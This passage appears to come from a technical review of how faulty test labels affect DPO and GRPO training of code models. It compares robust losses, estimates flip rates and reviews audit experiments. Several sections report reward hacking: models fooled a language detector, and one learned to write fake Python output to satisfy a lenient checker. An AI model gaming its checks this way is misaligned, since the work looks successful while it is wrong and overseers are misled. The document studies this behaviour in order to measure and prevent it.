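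After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing reached 0.83. This is close to an ideal test of the theory, because the flips were random, the researchers set the flip rate, and the classifier could score every answer.

One test of robust DPO used Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, where the true error rate is unknown. Of the four flip rates tried, 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8 percent, robust DPO by 51.2 percent and smoothing by 39.2 percent.

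Liang and colleagues found smaller benefits. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on two datasets, UltraFeedback (answers to varied instructions) and TL;DR. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and each score is the percentage of comparisons the model won, with ties counting as half.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
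|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Label smoothing | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO with no added label flips and with 20 percent added flips, and slightly better with 40 percent. Liang and colleagues suggest that it does poorly because the flip rate it assumes has to match the true rate, which nobody knows in practice.

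ROPO's large lead over DPO on TL;DR is partly due to longer training. With 20 percent of labels flipped, ROPO scored 77.8 percent after three training passes, while DPO scored 56.8 percent after one. After one pass, ROPO scored 68.8 percent.

ROPO's extra loss term appears to help more than its filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method. With 40 percent of the preference labels in UltraFeedback flipped, replacing the DPO loss with the extra term raised the score from 82.7 to 86.3 percent. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1 percent, and adding the newly sampled answers then lowered it slightly.

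*CompassDPO* reports a similar experiment with Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs labelled by which answer is safer. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred answer. A separate classifier counted unsafe answers.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe answers, 0% flipped | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
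| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| *CompassDPO* | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

The model had a win rate of 40.2 percent before preference training, so DPO's gain was small to begin with. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, DPO lost about three-fifths of that gain, while Dr. DPO and *CompassDPO* lost about a quarter of theirs.

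Most of the difference between methods was already present with no added flips, where Dr. DPO led DPO by 13 points. The original labels may contain errors that contribute to this gap, but differences in how fast the methods train could also contribute. All methods trained for a single pass at the same learning rate, but robust DPO gives every pair a larger weight than DPO does, and smoothing gives every pair a smaller one. Win rates on three larger models with no added flips followed the same order. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 82.1 percent with robust DPO, 69.2 with DPO and 59.5 with smoothing. Some of robust DPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from taking larger training steps.

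None of these experiments involves code. A limited search for robust losses tested on code pairs labelled by running programs found no such experiment.

### Why test errors differ from random flips

The derivation of robust DPO assumes that every pair has a correct order and that each label has the same independent chance of being swapped. Faulty tests break both assumptions. Most mislabelled code pairs are ties, with no correct order. The errors also cluster on certain problems, and a test that misses a bug will pass the same wrong program every time.

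If chance decides the order of a tied pair, for instance when a busy machine makes one of two correct programs time out, the tie acts like a label flipped with probability one half. Over many such pairs the model learns no preference, which is the right result for a tie. The formula for flipped labels gives the same result, since a preference of one half stays the same at any flip rate. These ties still add random variation to training, which may not average out in a small dataset.

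DPO's updates don't cancel out when test results determine the order of each pair. In the character-removal problem, programs B and D are both wrong, but the tests miss B's bug and catch D's. Every pair made from them therefore ranks B first, so the updates all favour B.

The next table compares the preferences for the first program in each pair that models learn under the three losses. The two adjusted losses use a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.18$. If the labels favour the first program with frequency $g$, ordinary DPO gives a preference of $g$, smoothing gives $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)g$, and robust DPO gives $(g-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If the last formula exceeds 1, training keeps raising the preference towards 1. The column of right answers is based only on correctness.

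| Pair | Labels that favour the first program | Right answer | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D, every label right | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1, still pushing |
| A over D, 18% of labels flipped at random | 82% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Two correct programs, order decided by chance | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D, both wrong, B's bug untested | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 1, still pushing |
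| B over C, always reversed | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 1, still pushing |

Robust DPO correctly handles random flips at the assumed rate and ties in random order. But no loss can distinguish a sound pair from a tie in which the response with an untested bug is always labelled as preferred, or from a pair that is always reversed, because all three have the same labels. Smoothing limits the damage from these two kinds of error by holding the margin to about 1.5. Robust DPO makes the damage worse, because it keeps pushing the model toward the buggy response with a weight of at least 0.28.

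Liang and colleagues argue that a single flip rate for both directions is reasonable in preference data, because swapping the two answers also reverses the label. This argument covers errors that depend on which answer comes first, but not errors that depend on the programs themselves, such as those caused by a missing test for a bug in one program.

The movie review experiment also lacked most near ties, an important feature of code data, because Chowdhury and colleagues removed pairs with similar scores. In *DSTC*, ties made up well over half of the pairs.

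### When the model's disagreement is informative

The table treats each kind of pair separately, but a model learns from all of them together. If a bug goes untested on one problem and tests catch it on a hundred others, the model will probably learn to avoid that bug. The faulty pair then has a negative margin, so Dr. DPO or ROPO will reduce its influence, while ordinary DPO would increase its weight.

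The same methods do harm when the error is widespread. Suppose that most test suites in a collection never use zero as an input. The model sees many pairs in which the preferred program mishandles zero. If a few suites do test zero, their pairs are labelled correctly but conflict with what the model has learned. A filter that removes the pairs with the highest loss may discard the only examples that could correct the mistake.

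High-loss pairs can also be useful because they are hard. *CompassDPO* compared soft capping with a version that removed the high-loss part of each batch. Removal slightly improved some safety scores, but it lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and conversation, and the model refused harmless requests more often. For code, a pair like A over B, which differs in a single step, might look as suspicious as a mislabelled pair.

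Evidence from outside the test results could separate these cases. *Robust Preference Optimization (2024)* trains the model on the scores of a separate reward model instead of directly on the labels. This did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. It would help with a bug the tests miss only if the reward model had learned from better evidence. A reward model trained on the same test results would probably favour the same bug.

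### Estimating a flip rate for code

If a pipeline does use smoothing or robust DPO, it needs a flip rate. A rough one follows from the shares of wrong verdicts. Let $u$ be the share of passing programs that are correct and $v$ the share of failing programs that are wrong, as in the earlier pair calculation. Counting each reversed pair as one flip and each tied pair as half a flip gives

$$
\varepsilon=(1-u)(1-v)+\tfrac12\bigl[(1-u)v+u(1-v)\bigr]=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-u)+(1-v)\bigr].
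$$

The flip rate is therefore the average of the two shares of wrong verdicts. On the earlier medium problem, 32.9 percent of passing programs were wrong and 2.6 percent of failing programs were correct, so the flip rate is about 0.18. With the same tests, it is 0.40 on the hard problem and 0.125 on the easy one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* suggests that mislabelling rates from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most human annotation errors. Rates for code pairs can be well above this range. Applied to results from the separate tests used to check *DSTC*'s data, the formula gives 0.39 for the baseline pairs and 0.32 for the improved ones. At 0.39, robust DPO would need about 21 times as much data as DPO on clean labels.

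No single error rate suits a whole collection of problems. If a pipeline assumes 0.18 everywhere, robust DPO corrects for errors that don't exist on a problem with perfect tests, and keeps raising the preference. On the hard problem, where the rate is 0.40, ordinary DPO would learn a preference of 0.60 for the correct program, and robust DPO would raise it only to 0.66. Even the right average rate describes ties only if their order is random, and it rarely is when an untested bug causes the tie.

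Stronger tests can give a separate estimate of the flip rate for each problem. In the MBPP audit, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on leaky tasks failed the added tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. If every program that failed the original tests was wrong, the flip rates would be about 0.23 and 0.01. The 0.23 estimate is probably too high, since reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the suspected errors across all tasks. Still, separate rates for the two groups would describe this data much better than one average.

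Estimates for individual problems need more programs than most pipelines generate. If four programs pass the original tests and all four also pass the added ones, the share of wrong programs among those that pass the original tests could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Pooling problems with similar tests or similar pass rates gives steadier estimates.

Reruns can measure the part of the error that comes from chance. If a program fails a fraction $p$ of its runs, two independent runs give different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a correct program that fails 9.5 percent of the time, the verdicts would differ in 17 percent of such comparisons, so the pipeline can estimate the failure rate from how often they differ. The estimate will be too low if both runs share an overloaded machine.

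Another approach is to try several flip rates and keep the one that works best on held-out pairs, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with the human preferences. If the label errors are random, they lower every model's measured accuracy on the held-out pairs but should leave the better model ahead. If the tests miss a bug, the held-out labels contain the same error as the training labels, so the comparison may select the wrong flip rate. The held-out pairs therefore need labels from a stronger test suite. If there is enough compute to run that suite on the training programs too, the pipeline can correct or remove the wrong pairs, and it needs a flip rate only for errors that the stronger suite might still miss.

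## What training on flawed and repaired tests shows

Researchers measure the harm from wrong labels by training the same model more than once and changing only the tests or the tasks, because the share of wrong labels in a dataset doesn't show how much harm they do. The main experiments of this kind use GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, rather than DPO. GRPO compares each new program's test reward with the average reward for a group of programs written for the same problem. It then raises the probability of programs that score above the average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

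The size of each push is the program's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct programs that pass, one wrong program that passes and four that fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the four passing programs each have an advantage of +1 and the four failing programs have −1. If a new test catches the wrong program, its advantage drops to −0.77 and the advantage of each correct program rises to +1.29.

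### Original and added tests on MBPP

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, with rewards from either the original tests or only the tests that MBPP+ adds. Everything else was the same, and each version was trained five times for 400 steps, with different random seeds. The paper preregistered the comparison, fixing the main analysis before there were any results.

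Both versions then attempted 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, and were scored with the added tests. The version trained on the stronger tests had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher, and the 95 percent upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points. That bound is below 1.5 points, the limit set in advance for a loss from weak tests to count as minor.

Both versions improved despite the small gap between them, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. Five runs can't reliably detect a true gap of between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so stronger tests may have had a modest benefit. The scoring may also have slightly favoured the version with stronger tests, because the same project generated the added tests for training and for scoring.

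During training, the version with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, close to the 8.82 percent of its programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. The extra reward therefore mostly reflects gaps in the tests, and anyone who chose between the two versions by training reward would have picked the wrong one.

Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave the same overall result. But on the MBPP tasks alone, the Llama results varied too much to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

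The paper also includes a check for harm on the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to leak. For the first model, training with the stronger tests gave scores 1.60 points higher on these tasks and 0.03 points higher on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60 percent of the 1.60-point gap, and the DeepSeek model showed a gap of 1.39 points in the opposite direction. These results are too inconsistent to count as evidence of harm.

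### Existing mistakes, not new ones

The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed about the same during training. It was 15.3 percent for the untrained model, 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. The share would have grown if the model had learned which mistakes the tests miss and made them more often.

The paper reports a repeat of the experiment with the other two models, run for 800 steps in case 400 had been too few. The share again did not grow. For the DeepSeek model, this is fairly strong evidence that the share does not grow, but the Llama experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63 percent of the time.

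Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes, and a search for reward hacking, in which a program exploits the tests without solving the problem, found no signs of it. Training could still have raised the probability of wrong programs too slightly to show up in samples, so the paper compared the probabilities of wrong and correct programs that passed the tests and were similar in length. In the two models it checked, training had not detectably favoured the wrong ones.

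GRPO's rewards help explain this. A false positive and a correct program in the same group have the same advantage, so the reward does not favor either. The exception is a group in which every passing program is a false positive. Only wrong code was reinforced in those groups, yet its share still did not grow.

The paper concludes that training reinforced mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones. It limits this conclusion to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and the training lengths tested.

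### Audited tasks from SWE-Gym

The audit of SWE-Gym by Zhang and colleagues found much higher error rates on much longer tasks, and their training experiment found a clearer benefit from fixing them. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set kept the issues and tests as they were.
- The filtered set replaced the 77 original tasks that the untrained model never solved with tasks that it sometimes solved.
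- The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit, some of them after a repair.
- The last set added 493 tests for false positives to the audited set.

The audited and original sets were about equally hard for the untrained model, which succeeded in 49.8 percent of attempts on the audited set and 48.3 percent on the original. The two sets shared 314 tasks. Only 42 audited tasks had a requirement added to the issue, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The original set was cleaner than a random sample of SWE-Gym, because Zhang and colleagues had already excluded tasks with unclear issues and limited the share of tasks that were never solved.

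Each set was used to train three models, which then attempted 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of repository tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed and the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
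| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Audited, with tests for false positives | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | 4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks produced larger gains than training on the original ones, by 2.4 points on the first benchmark and 2.7 on the second. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when Zhang and colleagues averaged the two benchmarks, all three audited runs gained more than all three original runs. If the two task sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The result is promising but not conclusive, because it comes from only three runs per task set on one model.

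On 100 separate tasks used to track progress, the two models scored similarly for the first 40 steps. The model trained on original tasks later fell to 48.0 percent at step 80, from a peak of 52.5 percent at step 30, while the model trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0 percent. The first pass through the 512 tasks ended at about step 32, so repeated training on the same faulty tests may have contributed to the decline, but the experiment did not test this. The scores in the table come from each run's best point on the tracking tasks, so they don't reflect the later decline.

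### Why a pass-rate filter doesn't help

Dropping the tasks that a model never solves would remove 40 percent of the original set's faulty tasks, but this would mostly save computation, because those faulty tasks taught the model little. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program has the same reward, and the never-solved faulty tasks produced 11.1 percent of all groups but only 0.9 percent of the groups with mixed rewards.

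Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm. They made up 16.6 percent of the original set and 19.5 percent of its groups with mixed rewards, and a pass-rate filter keeps all of them. For example, the hidden test in the pandas task requires the developers' exact warning, so GRPO makes that wording more probable even though it has no bearing on whether the fix works.

In the filtered set, 70.8 percent of groups had mixed rewards, compared with 65.9 percent in the audited set and 61.6 percent in the original set. The filtered set also had the highest training reward, but its average gain on the benchmarks was no better than the original set's. That result depends on one bad run, without which the filtered set would have been slightly ahead. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more reliable, since it stays at 1.6 points or more no matter which run is left out.

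The audit may have helped both by removing sometimes-solved tasks with misleading rewards and by leaving never-solved tasks that the model could learn to solve. During training, 7.6 percent of attempts on the never-solved tasks in the audited set passed, compared with 0.8 percent of attempts on the faulty never-solved tasks in the original set. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

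### Tests for false positives, and what a benchmark can hide

The new tests for false positives covered 143 of the 512 audited tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches. Scores on the held-out tasks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

The benchmark scores may understate the benefit because the benchmarks' own tests also pass some wrong patches. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are correct and 12 are wrong but pass, for a score of 62. After training with better tests, 56 are correct and 6 are wrong but pass, so the score is still 62 even though the model has improved. Benchmark tests often pass wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

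Other evidence suggests that any hidden benefit was small. On the 143 tasks that had new tests, the training reward was about 13 points lower with the tests than without them. When Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from models trained without them, the reward fell by almost as much. In the two runs they compared, training with the new tests raised the rate of passing them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points, so the models had hardly learned to avoid the mistakes those tests catch.

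The MBPP experiment is less open to this objection because it used the added tests to score the held-out tasks. Its small gap therefore can't come from scoring with the same three tests that the weaker version trained on.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks without changing their issues or tests, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4 to 62.0 percent. A model can evidently learn a great deal from unaudited tasks. *Arctic-SWE* also reports that stronger tests improved held-out scores in another experiment, on 4,889 tasks whose tests were too loose. Zhang and colleagues point out that this result comes from single runs. They saw no clear gain from their own new tests, but note that these covered only about a quarter of the tasks in their set, which could explain the result.

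For programming contests, Zhang and colleagues cite CodeContests+ and HardTests as evidence that tests with fewer errors improve reinforcement learning. A contest problem fully specifies which outputs are correct, so better tests can remove most label errors. Repairing SWE-Gym, by contrast, almost always required changing the issues rather than the tests.

### Random reward errors

Results on noisy rewards seem to conflict until random errors are separated from errors that recur on the same kind of program. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors. Let $a$ again be the chance that a wrong program passes and $b$ the chance that a correct program fails. A correct program then has an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one an average reward of $a$, so their average advantages under GRPO differ by

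$$
\frac{(1-b)-a}{\sigma_r}=\frac{J}{\sigma_r},\qquad J=1-a-b,
$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, training makes correct programs more probable, and errors only slow it down. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction, and if $J$ is negative, it favours wrong programs.

Rad and colleagues checked this by randomly flipping rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. With $J=0.3$, the model reached 16.0 percent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when all were false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives 20.8 percent for clean rewards. The theory predicts the same accuracy in all three cases only after unlimited training.

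Rad and colleagues link the difference between false positives and false negatives to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress without false negatives, and the opposite happened. The advantage formula explains the result better. When 15 percent of programs are correct, $\sigma_r$ is 0.21 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. GRPO divides by $\sigma_r$, so the push toward correct programs is about twice as strong with only false negatives.

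MBPP's original tests have a high $J$. About half of the programs written during training failed the added tests, and 8.82 percent of all programs passed the original tests but failed the added ones. The original tests therefore passed roughly 18 percent of the wrong programs, which puts $J$ at about 0.8. But $J$ can be much lower on a single task. It is zero if all the wrong programs share a bug that the tests miss, and negative if the tests also reject some correct programs.

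Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly flipped test results while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. When they flipped all the results for a group of programs at once, the average validation reward stayed within 1 point of its level without flipping for up to 20 percent of groups flipped, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. It fell substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the true loss at 20 percent could be as large as 2.9 points.

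Flipping all the results in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens with probability $p$, an advantage $A$ becomes $(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$ on average, which keeps the correct sign as long as $p$ is below one half. Flipping the results of individual programs did more damage, because it scrambles the order within a group. With 10 percent of programs flipped, the best validation reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.900 with clean tests, though some of these figures come from only two runs.

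Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they say this doesn't represent persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects to random flips in general, because pipelines mostly use deterministic checks.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied persistent errors by adding them to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, mainly with a variant of GRPO.

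False negatives only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

False positives did more lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3 percent with "Certainly", 0.6 percent with "python", and 85.6 percent with the clean checker.

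The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused a plateau. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of wrong answers that passed but gave worse results, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

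Using the perfect checker on one training step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. A coding pipeline could try running an expensive test suite on only some training steps, though Egashira and colleagues tested this approach only on arithmetic.

MBPP's false positives are also persistent, but they did not cause a collapse. Each one usually depends on a bug in one task, so the model can't earn rewards everywhere through a single habit, like writing "python". A flaw shared by many test suites, such as never using zero as an input, could be more dangerous because it would reward the same omission on every affected task.

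### What carries over to DPO

These experiments don't directly measure how test errors affect DPO, but some of the findings should carry over, most clearly the result on pass-rate filters. Tasks that the model never solves yield no preference pairs, so the tasks left in a DPO pipeline resemble the filtered set and still need an audit.

The small effect of false positives on MBPP is harder to apply to DPO. In the group with three correct passing programs and one wrong one, GRPO reinforces all four equally, so three-quarters of the upward push goes to correct code. A DPO pipeline that takes one random pair from the group picks the wrong program as the preferred one a quarter of the time. Over many problems the average is the same, but DPO fixes its pairs in advance, so when a pair is wrong, training reinforces the bug on every pass through the data. Under GRPO, the mixture changes as the model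 improves. Once six correct programs and one wrong one pass, only a seventh of the push goes to the wrong code.

DPO can also introduce new mistakes, because it can train a model on programs that another model wrote. *CodeDPO* trained small models on a larger model's programs, and a false positive in such data could contain a bug that the small model would rarely have written. GRPO can reward only programs that the model itself writes, so the MBPP experiment was more likely to reinforce old errors than to create new ones.

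The collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed seems less likely with stored pairs. In their experiments, the model wrote more and more answers that triggered the error, and each one earned a reward. A fixed dataset can't gain more of these answers during training. But the risk returns if a pipeline repeatedly builds new pairs from the latest model's programs. A model can also learn a bad habit from a fixed dataset if many of the chosen programs share it.

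A direct experiment would generate one set of programs and label it twice, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. It would then train the same model with DPO on each set of pairs and score both versions with a separate set of tests. The comparisons in *CodeDPO* and *DSTC* don't isolate the effect of the tests, because they changed how the pipeline selected pairs. Stronger tests also change which problems yield a pair, so the experiment would have to match the number and difficulty of problems across the two training sets, as Zhang and colleagues did for SWE-Gym.
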